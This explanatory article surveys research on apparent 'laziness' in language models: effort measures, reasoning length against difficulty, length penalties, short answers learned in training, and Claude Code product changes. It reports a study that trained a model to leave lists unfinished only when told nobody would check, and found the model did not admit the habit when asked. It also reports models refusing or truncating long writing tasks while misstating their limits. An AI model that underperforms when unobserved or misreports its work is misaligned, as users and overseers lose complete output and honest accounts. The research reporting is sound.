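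Chen and colleagues tested the ratio on four models, two of them at three effort settings each, which made eight variants. They sampled 25 answers to each question in four benchmarks, three from mathematics contests and one of graduate-level science questions. For each combination of variant and benchmark, they sorted the answers into five bins by ratio and calculated the correlation between ratio and average accuracy across the bins. The correlation averaged 0.687 and was negative in only 2 of the 32 combinations. The average correlation between number of tokens and accuracy was −0.594, so longer answers tended to be wrong more often.

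The contrast with token count is smaller than it looks, because a measure that simply favored shorter answers would have scored 0.594. One based on the model's confidence scored 0.605. The result also depends on the distance measure used in step 2. On one contest, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.869 using the chosen measure and −0.698 using a closely related one, Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chen and colleagues also applied the final conversion step directly to middle layers, which Gupta and colleagues warn can give unreliable results. Gupta and colleagues instead used an existing translator for each layer.

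Averaging accuracy within five bins makes the relationship look stronger than it would for single answers, because it removes nearly all the variation that the ratio fails to explain. Suppose accuracy rises from 68 percent in the lowest bin to 69, 70, 71 and 72 percent in the others. The correlation across the five bins is then 1, but the correlation between an answer's bin and whether that answer is correct is only about 0.03.

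### More computation, but less accuracy

To generate text faster, some models include a small extra module that quickly guesses the main network's next prediction. In *Multiple Token Divergence*, Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) measure how far the full network's prediction departs from that guess. If a module of perhaps one layer gives nearly the same prediction, the full network probably did nothing complicated. A large gap suggests that the deeper computation mattered.

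They first trained small models on five artificial tasks, only one of which required working out an unfamiliar formal language from examples. The best version of the measure was high on that task and low on the other four, which included copying and reciting memorized sequences. They then applied it to MiMo-7B, an existing model, on mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Harder problems tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.179, so difficulty accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in scores between solutions.

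However, correct answers tended to have lower divergence. Between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, the correct one had the lower divergence 67.1 percent of the time. An ordinary measure of how predictable the text was to the model that wrote it identified the correct answer more often, 73.3 percent of the time.

Correct answers are thus associated with more apparent effort on the deep-thinking ratio but less on Multiple Token Divergence, though both are meant to measure computational effort. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the measures and the models differ. Herrmann and colleagues report that an earlier measure of theirs gave the opposite result on a Llama model, and they suggest that some models overcomplicate their reasoning while others oversimplify it. They also admit that Multiple Token Divergence may respond to simple patterns that the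 small module can't handle.

### Exertion or difficulty

Both measures may reflect how difficult a token or problem is. As with people, a harder task can require more of a system without the system trying harder. For example, a model may settle on a noun only at layer 33 because many nouns fit the context.

Difficulty can also make a measure correlate misleadingly with accuracy, because models get easy questions right more often. Bulut demonstrates this with a score that gives the chance that a measure ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, where guessing scores 0.5. A signal from a model's hidden states after four tokens scored 0.849 when he pooled answers to different problems, but 0.496 among answers to the same problem. The signal had identified easy problems but didn't predict which attempts at a given problem would succeed.

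Other measures show the same weakness to varying degrees. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a measure of confidence scored 0.801 on pairs of answers to different questions and 0.583 on pairs that shared a question. Length can also mislead. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" scored 0.807, but 0.474 after controlling for length. Hidden states sometimes carry information about a particular attempt, however. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.740 for a looped model on 73 pairs of answers that shared a question.

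*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) compares only answers to the same problem, then subtracts whatever the length of the answer already predicts. The same test would suit the deep-thinking ratio. Chen and colleagues do not report such an analysis, but one of their experiments is a partial substitute. They sampled 48 answers to each problem, kept the half with the highest ratio over the first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. On the AIME 2025 contest, GPT-OSS-120B reached 94.7 percent this way, versus 92.7 percent for a vote among all 48 answers and 87.3 percent for a vote among the shortest half.

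The ratio probably carries some information about individual attempts. Difficulty cannot explain why it favored some of the 48 answers to the same problem over others, and a preference for short answers does not seem to explain it either. But the improvement over the full vote is less than one problem in a contest of 30, and the model did not necessarily try harder on the good attempts. It may simply use different words when it starts on a promising approach than when it starts on a poor one.

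An experimenter can separate exertion from difficulty by keeping the questions the same and changing only how hard the model is told to work. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, whose effort setting changes the system prompt but not the weights. At higher settings the model was more accurate, but its deep-thinking ratio fell. If the ratio measured exertion, this would mean the model exerted itself less when told to work harder.

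They suggest that at higher settings the model moves computation from depth to length, revising each token less but writing many more. They add that a longer answer increases the ratio's denominator. That lowers the ratio only if the additional tokens settle earlier than the others, and the total number of deep-thinking tokens may still rise. In the geometry example, the long, wrong answer had a lower ratio than the correct one (13.9 percent against 19.0) but more deep-thinking tokens (about 3,850 against 710).

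## Effort as tokens spent, and what makes a model stop

Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure a model's effort within a forward pass, so most count what the model does before it stops. This includes the reasoning tokens it writes, the tool calls it makes (to open a file or run a program, for example) and the checks it runs on its own result. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) measures reasoning effort by the length of the chain of thought.

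The most useful count depends on the task. When a coding agent opened 11 of the 80 files a user gave it, the number of files opened revealed the omission. A token count might have hidden it, because an agent can write pages about files it never opened. No count measures quality. For example, a model that repeats the same check five times uses more tokens without learning anything new.

A model's stopping policy is the learned tendency that determines when it ends its reasoning, its tool use or its answer. Stopping is a prediction, because one of the possible next tokens ends the reasoning or the answer.

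### Whether models spend more where people do

In a 2025 *PNAS* study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave reasoning models and human volunteers the same seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with colored grids. They timed the people but counted the models' reasoning tokens, because a model's processing time depends mostly on its hardware, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

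*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1's token counts with human response times. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57, which means that token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in human times. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97, but it rests on only seven data points.

Question length could explain some of the match between human response times and model token counts, since a longer question takes people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this on problems that ask for the likeliest explanation of some facts. Question length correlated with human response time at 0.669, but GPT-OSS-120B's token counts still predicted human times after the researchers controlled for length.

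The match between reasoning tokens and the time people take does not extend to every task. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, asked which of two options was closer in meaning to an Italian word or an invented one. Of eight correlations between tokens and human times, only one, at 0.28, was statistically reliable. Eight tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. The task calls for quick intuition, so there may have been little to reason about.

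### Whether the length responds to difficulty

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026), Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues objected that these correlations do not show that the model reasons as people do. They varied how much GPT-OSS-120B reasoned on six of de Varda's tasks, and in one condition removed the reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. In a set of 12 sums, people took longer over two-digit numbers than one-digit numbers, but the model wrote a similar number of tokens for both. They suggest that training data pair harder problems with longer worked solutions, and that the model may simply reproduce this pattern.

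Their accuracy result matters for laziness whoever is right about the correlations, because if a model does a task equally well without reasoning, stopping early causes no shortfall. But the result is weaker evidence against de Varda and colleagues, because a model can write more on hard problems even when it doesn't need to. Some of the tasks were also too easy to show any benefit from reasoning. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) left arithmetic out of a later analysis because all the models were at the top of the scale.

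Hu and Wang then ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on the same six tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correlation across tasks between token counts and human times was 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892 respectively. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost the same number of tokens at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how much the model may write, but that training has already fixed how it distributes tokens among problems.

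They also compared easier sums with harder ones, such as sums without carrying and sums with it. Models spent more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. Vankov and colleagues could reply that a well-learned pattern of lengths would produce the same result. That reply fits less well with another result Hu and Wang cite. Models trained to imitate the reasoning of other models kept the long format, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, against 0.64 for the models they imitated, which had learned by reinforcement. If copying lengths from examples were enough, the imitators should have come closer to 0.64.

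Hu and Wang tested only two models, both from one family. Their statistical test used 12 pairs of correlations (two models on six tasks) and gave Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43, meaning the data were about 2.4 times as likely if the setting had no effect on the correlation as if it had one. By convention, a ratio below three is only weak evidence, so the test was inconclusive, as they acknowledge.

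A stable correlation would not show whether the setting changes effort. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithms of the token counts, so tripling every count would add the same constant to each logarithm and leave the correlation unchanged. Telling whether the setting caps token use or scales it requires comparing the counts themselves. In these two models the counts changed little, although they changed more on tasks that drew longer reasoning.

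The effort setting has a much larger effect in some other models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that, in one condition, reasoning made GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its setting unchanged, cost about three times as much when the researchers added a default option to the input. But spending more does not guarantee better answers. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), raising the effort setting made no significant difference on two tests of reasoning about other people's mental states.

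### Models that fail slowly

Wang reanalyzed de Varda's data to test whether longer attempts at the same problem succeed more often than shorter ones. On the grid puzzles, successful human attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than failed ones. But the models' failed attempts were about 26 percent longer than their successful ones.

The estimates for intuitive reasoning were in the same direction, though the difference for humans was not statistically significant. On a third task, which involved relations between items, the direction for the models depended on how Wang grouped the data, and each model made only five to eight errors.

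These findings count against the idea that reasoning models usually fail because they give up. In the grid data, the human attempts are better candidates for failure from lack of effort. In the fastest quarter of failed human attempts, the median person made 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The failed model attempts look more like searches that did not converge. They contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful attempts of the same length and, on the third task, more repeated phrases.

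These are averages, so a minority of the models' failures may still have been short. Each model tried each problem only once, so Wang could compare different models on the same problem but not one model's good and bad attempts at it. *How AI agents search* found a similar but weaker pattern in agents that search for information. Correct answers mostly came with shorter and less repetitive traces, but the effects were small and did not appear in every agent.

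People looking for their keys stop when they find them, so successful searches tend to be short even though searching longer improves the chance of success. For the same reason, short successful attempts by models don't show that models should stop sooner. Wang proposes testing this directly by randomly assigning token budgets to repeated attempts at the same problem and comparing success rates. Bulut's experiment with two small models came close to this, and a larger budget greatly helped only one of them.

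### Puzzles on which reasoning shrinks

The best-known evidence that models give up comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

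The models at first wrote more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew. Near the size at which accuracy fell almost to zero, they started writing fewer, even though most were well below their length limits. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote, arguing that the models were shortening their answers. In someone else's replication, a model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. If he is right, the models could solve the puzzle and stopped anyway, which is close to what users mean by laziness.

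The length limit cannot explain the failures. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the full list takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks, and the list for 12 disks would still fit within 64,000. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before that point and suggests that they misjudge their own limits. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. This casts doubt on Lawsen's suggestion, because a model that was only abbreviating should have made no mistakes in the moves it did write. Giving the models the solution method also did not help.

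Lawsen was right that some larger versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those versions and noted that most models had already failed with three pairs.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not be the obstacle. The model still failed at around eight disks, and its tokens per request again fell. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at only four disks but kept using tokens, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

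On solvable versions of the river puzzle, Gemini succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where it also spent the most tokens. Models therefore do not always cut their reasoning short when they fail. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the model spends fewer tokens when it judges a puzzle too hard, but they measured only tokens and success, with ten trials of each version.

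Shrinking reasoning is laziness in the behavioral sense only if the model could have solved the puzzle by continuing. For the Tower of Hanoi, the early errors and the paired models' failure to succeed by persisting suggest that it mostly could not. Some of the shrinkage may not reflect less work, because Shojaee and colleagues counted only the tokens written before the answer, and Lawsen notes that on large puzzles models go straight to the final list of moves.

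### When it pays to stop

A simple model of training can produce both the long failures and the shrinking reasoning. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and deducts a length penalty of λ for each token. Let p(n) be the chance of a correct answer if the model stops after n tokens. The expected reward is then

p(n) − λn

If the model writes m more tokens, the expected reward becomes p(n + m) − λ(n + m). Continuing pays when this is larger, which simplifies to

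p(n + m) − p(n) > λm

In words, it pays to continue as long as the expected gain in success exceeds the price of the extra tokens.

Suppose that 1,000 more tokens would raise the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.83. If λ, the penalty per token, is 0.00001, the total penalty is 0.01, which is less than the gain of 0.03, so the model should continue. If λ is 0.00005, the total penalty is 0.05 and the model should stop. The table applies the same two values of λ to other problems, with invented numbers.

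| Problem | Success if it stops now | Success after 1,000 more tokens | Gain | At a price of 0.01 | At a price of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.985 | 0.005 | Stop | Stop |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.03 | Continue | Stop |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Continue | Continue |
| Out of reach | 0.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Stop | Stop |

Under this rule, reasoning gets longer as problems get harder, then shorter once a problem is out of reach, as it did in Apple's puzzles. It can also run long on attempts that fail. In Wang's version, an agent weighs the expected improvement from one more unit of thinking against the resources it uses. Wang suggests that models persist because further search keeps looking worthwhile. But if we infer the expected gain from when the model stops, the rule can explain any behavior. We can test it only by measuring the gain separately, for instance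 with Wang's random budgets.

A user might value a correct answer at v instead of 1 but pay the same price for tokens. She would want the model to continue whenever 0.03v exceeds the price, which at a price of 0.05 means whenever v is more than about 1.67. If it is, she could fairly say that the second model stops too early. That model is as able as the first, since both have a 0.83 chance of success after the extra tokens, but the developer has set a higher price on tokens, relative to success, than she would.

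However, she would struggle to notice the difference in this example, because she would need more than 2,000 answers from each model to reliably tell an 80 percent success rate from an 83 percent one. A few answers, good or bad, are therefore poor evidence of whether a model's stopping policy is too strict.

The rule is harder to apply when progress comes in jumps. Suppose the next 1,000 tokens of a proof would add nothing, but the next 5,000 would raise the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.60. If every 1,000 tokens must add an average of 0.05 to the chance of success to be worth using, 5,000 tokens must add 0.25. They would add 0.50, so the model should continue. A model that had learned to look only 1,000 tokens ahead would stop. It would seem lazy on tasks that take many tokens before any progress appears, even though it required no more gain per token than another model.

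### What a length penalty changes

According to MIT News, developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones. If there is no penalty for length (λ = 0), a model maximizes its expected reward by continuing as long as more reasoning makes a correct answer even slightly more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes behavior that fits this. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write longer and longer reasoning during reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1 often checks its work several times after reaching the correct answer.

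According to the formula, a small penalty should mainly remove checks of this kind, which rarely change the answer. A larger penalty should also remove reasoning that would have corrected some mistakes, so accuracy should fall. Developers can find the penalty at which accuracy starts to fall by training the same model with several penalties and comparing length and accuracy, separately for easy and hard problems.

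The penalty's effect also depends on whether the developer applies it to wrong answers. In the formula above, it applies to them, so a model that is likely to fail does best to fail quickly. Suppose it has written 1,000 tokens on a very hard problem, and 1,000 more would raise its chance of success from 0.01 to 0.03. If the penalty is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, the gain of 0.02 is smaller than the added penalty, so the model should stop. If the developer deducts the penalty only from correct answers, stopping has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.0095, and continuing has 0.03 × 0.90, or 0.027, so the model should continue. Two models trained with the same penalty per token could therefore differ in how readily they abandon hard problems.

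Training also works on many problems at once, and a model can adjust the length of its responses only to differences it detects. If a request for a complicated program resembles thousands of requests that needed only a few lines, the model may stop early, even if the penalty on length is mild. The user would see a shortfall because the model misjudged how much work the task needed.

### Whether a price on tokens is an aversion to effort

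λ is a number in the developer's training program. A deployed model receives no reward and pays nothing for its tokens, so it is not avoiding a charge when it stops. What it retains is a stopping policy, which other kinds of training, such as short example answers, could also have produced. On its own, then, λ describes how the developer trained the policy, and it would be wrong to infer from the penalty alone that the model is averse to effort.

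The policy could still amount to an aversion in the functional sense, which depends only on how the model behaves. An experimenter could test this by estimating how much another 1,000 tokens would improve the model's chance of success at the point where it stops. If the model stops at about the same gain in mathematics, programming and document checking, and continues for longer when told that a mistake would be serious, it behaves as if it were weighing token use against other aims. If it stops after about the same number of tokens whatever the gain, it only has a habit of producing responses of a certain length.

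Token counts tend to rise with difficulty, which a habit of writing to a fixed length would not explain. But DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly checks correct answers, which suggests that the expected gain from further reasoning does not closely control when it stops.

Even if a model consistently weighs tokens against other goals, it might be averse to length rather than work, since a length penalty deducts the same amount for every token. An experimenter could test this by letting the model choose between copying 2,000 tokens of text and solving a logic problem that takes 500, provided it does both reliably. A model averse to length should choose the logic problem. If it consistently chose copying, and also chose the longer but easier task in other pairs, that would suggest an aversion to effort.

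## Short answers as a learned style

A developer can teach a model to stop early without penalizing longer answers. In supervised fine-tuning, a common early stage of post-training, the model learns to reproduce example answers one token at a time. Each example ends with an end-of-answer marker, which the model learns to predict just as it learns to predict a comma. If nearly all the examples end within 500 words, the model will tend to stop within about 500 words too, even when a user asks for 3,000. It does this without weighing the value of another paragraph against the effort of writing it.

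### How example answers set the length

*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked eight models of the time for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. No model wrote more than about 2,000 words, although none had reached its output limit.

LongWriter investigated the cause of short answers by training three copies of an open model, GLM-4-9B, on a set of 180,000 example answers, leaving out those longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words respectively. The longest texts the copies then wrote were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The second training set kept 98 percent of the examples and the third kept 99.9 percent, so adding about 3,400 answers of between 1,000 and 2,000 words was enough to double the maximum. The model had already read much longer documents before post-training, so it did not lack exposure to long text.

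However, the experiment covered one fairly small model, and leaving out the long answers also left out the requests that called for them. The copies may have learned that answers are short, or they may never have learned how to respond to a request for a long article.

Bai and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction. They added 6,000 answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the original examples, and the trained models began to write more than 10,000 words. The long answers came from GPT-4o, which normally stopped at about 2,000 words. The researchers had it plan each text and then write one paragraph at a time, which brought it to about 20,000 words. An automated judge rated the results about as highly as GPT-4o's ordinary answers. Its 2,000-word answers were therefore far shorter than what it could write under other instructions.

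Many developers train their models on answers written by another developer's model. As Bai and colleagues point out, such examples are limited by how much that model can write, which may help explain why models from different companies stopped at the same length. A few months later, *Language Models can Self-Lengthen to Generate Long Texts* (2024) still found that most models struggled to write more than 4,000 words, and that training on longer examples lengthened their answers.

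### Requests for long texts

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on the same tasks with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words. The table shows roughly how many words four of the models wrote on average for English requests, calculated from the percentage deviations the paper reports. The last column shows a version of GLM-4-9B trained on the long examples from *LongWriter*.

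| Words requested | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B with long examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 950 | 1,080 | 940 | 1,780 |
| 2,048 | 1,110 | 2,190 | 1,290 | 2,790 |
| 4,096 | 1,020 | 4,260 | 1,640 | 4,260 |
| 8,192 | 980 | 1,640 | 2,130 | 5,650 |

GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 words whether it was asked for 1,024 or eight times as many. Training GLM-4-9B on long examples made it write much more, but it also overshot, producing nearly 1,800 words when asked for 1,024. The training raised its usual length without making it better at matching every request.

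Another model, o1-mini, exceeded a target of 1,024 words by 56 percent and fell 85 percent short of a target of 8,192. A habit of writing answers of a certain length explains both results, while avoiding work would explain only the second.

By 2025 some models were writing well beyond the earlier length limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, averaged about 6,000 words when the target was 8,192.

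The sudden drop in o3-mini's output has a different cause, frequent refusals. Zhang and colleagues counted two kinds of response that they call "lazy strategies". In a direct refusal, the model declines and writes fewer than 100 words. In a "refusal with attempt", it writes that the task is too long, then gives an outline, a summary or an opening section. Both were negligible up to 1,024 words and stayed below 5 percent for most models at 4,096. At 8,192 words they averaged more than 10 percent across all models, and approached 50 percent for o1-mini and o3-mini. In one reply, o3-mini wrote that it would not "be able to produce an output that long", though its output limit allowed far more.

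These rates are approximate because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry". That method misses responses that stop early without comment, and it could wrongly count a long story in which a character apologizes. Some refusals were also reasonable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet objected to writing an 8,192-word summary because a summary should be concise.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's safety training taught its models to decline very long requests, but they did not test this. They also report refusals from a model that had not been through post-training, so some of this behavior may come from the original training text.

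Part of the shortfall may come from miscounting. When Zhang and colleagues asked models how many words they had written, the answers were usually closer to the requested number than to the real one. GLM-4-9B reported the requested number itself. A model that writes 2,000 words and counts them as 4,000 may not detect the shortfall, which makes it closer to thoughtless than lazy. But miscounting alone does not explain GPT-4o's results, because a model that misjudges length should still write more when a user asks for eight times as much.

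Ma and Liu found a shortfall at more modest lengths. Besides GPT-4o's 326-word essay, they report that a DeepSeek model wrote 130 of the 1,000 words requested, and 712 when told to be exhaustive. On a multi-part physics question, the same instruction raised GPT-4o's answer from 313 words to 552 and DeepSeek's from 152 to 414. They labeled every answer written without that instruction as lazy.

This is weak evidence of a general habit. As noted earlier, the instruction and the sampling changed together, and the list did not get longer. Ma and Liu also used only three prompts. They scored completeness partly by looking for expected keywords, and GPT-4o's list scored 0.90 out of 1 with only five of the eight items. GPT-4o is an old model now, and the 326-word essay seems to have been unusual even for that model, which averaged about 950 words in *LIFEBENCH* when the target was 1,024.

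Omissions can also have a simpler cause than brevity. If a model has a small chance of missing each part of a task, its chance of missing at least one grows with the number of parts, as in the example of the eight-item list. Ma and Liu cite an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o, given ten instructions, followed all of them in only about 15 percent of cases.

### Preferences and unfinished code

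Training on human preferences can also shape the length of a model's answers, as in Singhal's example of reviewers who favored long ones. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to write more like the ones they choose. If reviewers tend to choose the shorter of two good answers, the model's answers get shorter.

Ma and Liu suggest that their results come from reviewers' preference for short answers, and that some reviewers may have wanted to save reading time. If so, it was the reviewers who were reluctant, and the model only learned which answers they chose. But Ma and Liu did not test this explanation, and the research they cite found that this kind of training can make answers either too short or too long. Bai and colleagues used preferences to improve their model's long answers.

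A third possible source is the code that models learn from. A programmer who explains a two-line change on a forum rarely reprints the 300-line file. She writes something like "rest of the function unchanged", because her readers want only the change. A model trained on many such answers may write the same comment for a user who needed the complete file. Companies do not publish enough about their training data to show how common these comments are, but an experiment with file formats offers indirect support for this explanation.

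Aider is an open-source tool that lets a language model edit a programmer's files. In late 2023 its developer built a test of 89 tasks, described in *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*. In each task, the model had to move a piece of code from one place in a large Python file to another. This is mostly copying, so a model that replaced the code with a comment such as "include original method body" could probably have written the code out.

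With Aider's existing format, in which the model writes the lines to find and then their replacement, GPT-4 Turbo left placeholder comments in place of code in 12 of the 89 tasks. When the developer switched to unified diffs, a standard format that marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, the number fell to 4. Programs usually read diffs and apply them automatically, and a program can't fill in a placeholder. The developer attributes the drop to the model writing as if for a program instead of a person. If so, the model had learned to leave code out when writing for people and did the same when a program would apply its edits.

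The test score rose from 20 to 61 percent, but this overstates the change in laziness. The gain is about 36 tasks, and only 12 tasks had contained lazy comments, so most of the gain must have had other causes, such as edits that no longer failed to apply.

The same caution applies to Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, which tested the model OpenAI released to reduce laziness. The new model scored worse than its predecessor with diffs and better with the older format. Because the results are mixed and the test also penalizes failed edits, they do not settle whether OpenAI's repair worked. The April version was "much more prone" to lazy coding than either earlier model, according to Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024).

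### A model trained to leave lists unfinished

In all these cases, researchers have to infer where the habit came from. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* avoids this problem by deliberately training the habit into Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote two answers to each of many requests. In one example, a customer support manager wants ten messages sorted into categories. One answer sorts all ten, and the other stops after the sixth without comment.

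The system prompts for the two answers differed in a single clause, which stated either that someone would check the output or that it would go straight to the user. The researchers trained the model to finish lists when the prompt mentioned a check or when there was no system prompt, and to stop after roughly 25 to 60 percent of the items when the prompt said the output would go straight to the user. They trained a second copy, the control, on complete answers only.

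They then questioned both copies about the habit. In one prompt, they asked why the model sometimes stops partway through a list and supplied the first words of the reply, "Honestly, the real reason I truncate multi-item tasks is". In other prompts, the model had to continue a report about an assistant that leaves lists unfinished. They ran ten prompts 100 times each and counted the replies that admitted the habit, described it or offered a cause. The two copies gave such replies at indistinguishable rates.

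The copy with a hidden habit of leaving lists unfinished was about as likely to admit to the habit or explain it as the control, which had no such habit. A model's answer about why it left a list unfinished is therefore weak evidence. Further training distinguished the copies better. After the researchers trained both on 450 examples of unfinished lists, updating only a small share of the weights, the copy with the hidden habit showed it more widely than the control did.

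The trained model meets most of the conditions for laziness in the full sense, but reluctance played no part in producing its behavior. It has a reason to sort all ten messages, can do so, and has no excuse for stopping at six. It also resembles the employee who cuts corners when nobody checks. However, it learned this behavior from answers that stopped early, and nothing in its training rewarded it for saving effort. Swapping the two system prompts during training could presumably have produced a model that finished its work only when nobody was checking.

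People can also learn to be lazy. A child who grows up among adults who leave jobs half done may become lazy, and we still use the word when we learn why. But the child has acquired a reluctance that affects new kinds of work and gives way when enough is at stake. The researchers trained their model only on lists. If it also began to skip tests in programming tasks and write thin essays, and did more when told that a mistake would be serious, the training would have produced something closer to a disinclination. Without such evidence, the model is lazy only in the behavioral sense.

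### What a learned style predicts

If short answers are a learned style, the same weights should give answers of about the same length in March and December, on busy and quiet days, and in every product with the same instructions and settings. A sudden change without new weights needs another explanation, such as a new instruction in the system prompt to be brief. New weights can make answers shorter or longer, as successive versions of GPT-4 Turbo may have done.

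If short answers are a learned style, an explicit request should also remove most of the shortfall, because the model has no reluctance to overcome. The evidence for this is mixed. Telling GPT-4o to be exhaustive may have tripled the length of Ma and Liu's essay, but it largely ignored word targets above about 1,000. Aider found that prompts about being tireless and diligent worked far less well than asking for edits as diffs. Telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000 lowered its score on Aider's test.

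These failures fit the explanation if the model had seen few long answers to such requests, because an instruction can produce a longer style only if the model has learned one. If it has not, the user has to change the form of the task, for example by asking for one paragraph at a time or for a format in which omissions are rare. GPT-4o reached 20,000 words by writing one paragraph at a time, though this took as many tokens as a single answer of that length, plus a plan. If it had been avoiding work, dividing the task into paragraphs should not have helped so much.

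## Product changes that make a model do less

The company that runs a product can make answers shorter overnight without changing the weights. It chooses the default effort setting and writes the system prompt. Its software determines how much of the earlier conversation, including the model's own reasoning, goes back to the model on each turn. A router, which picks a model for each request, may send a question to a smaller model.

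Limits on output can also leave an answer unfinished. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* states that the output limit on a request covers reasoning tokens as well as the answer. If the limit is 4,096 tokens and the model writes 3,500 reasoning tokens, 596 are left for the answer. Raising the effort setting without raising the limit can therefore cut an answer off.

In *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a post on Google's developer forum, a programmer reports that long coding tasks began to hit an output limit after an update to the editing software. The tasks finished normally after a downgrade to the previous version, failed again after a second update, and finished again after a second downgrade, with the same model and prompts throughout. This is one person's account, but few complaints about lazy models include such a good test.

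### Three changes to Claude Code

The best-documented case is Claude Code, which drew many complaints in the spring of 2026. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product. The company's API, through which developers use the models in their own software, was unaffected. Willison (2026) concluded that "the models themselves were not to blame".

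**The default effort setting.** Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default. Some users found that it reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks, so on 4 March it made medium the default. It announced the change in a dialog box and a release note. The note, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, described medium as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium.

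According to the report, Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April. However, the company's weekly release notes list the change for Pro and Max subscribers in the week of 20 April, so some may have stayed on medium for about two weeks longer.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to save tokens by clearing older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. As the model lost the record of its reasons, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also prevented the servers from reusing work they had already done on the conversation, which probably wasted tokens. The company believes this is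 why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to write a lot, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and found a 3 percent drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limit in place. It removed the line on 20 April.

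Anthropic's staff did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. According to InfoQ (2026), they were using different builds of the program, and the tests were too narrow to catch a 3 percent drop, which in any case takes many trials to detect. The memory bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and an unrelated change to the display of reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation.

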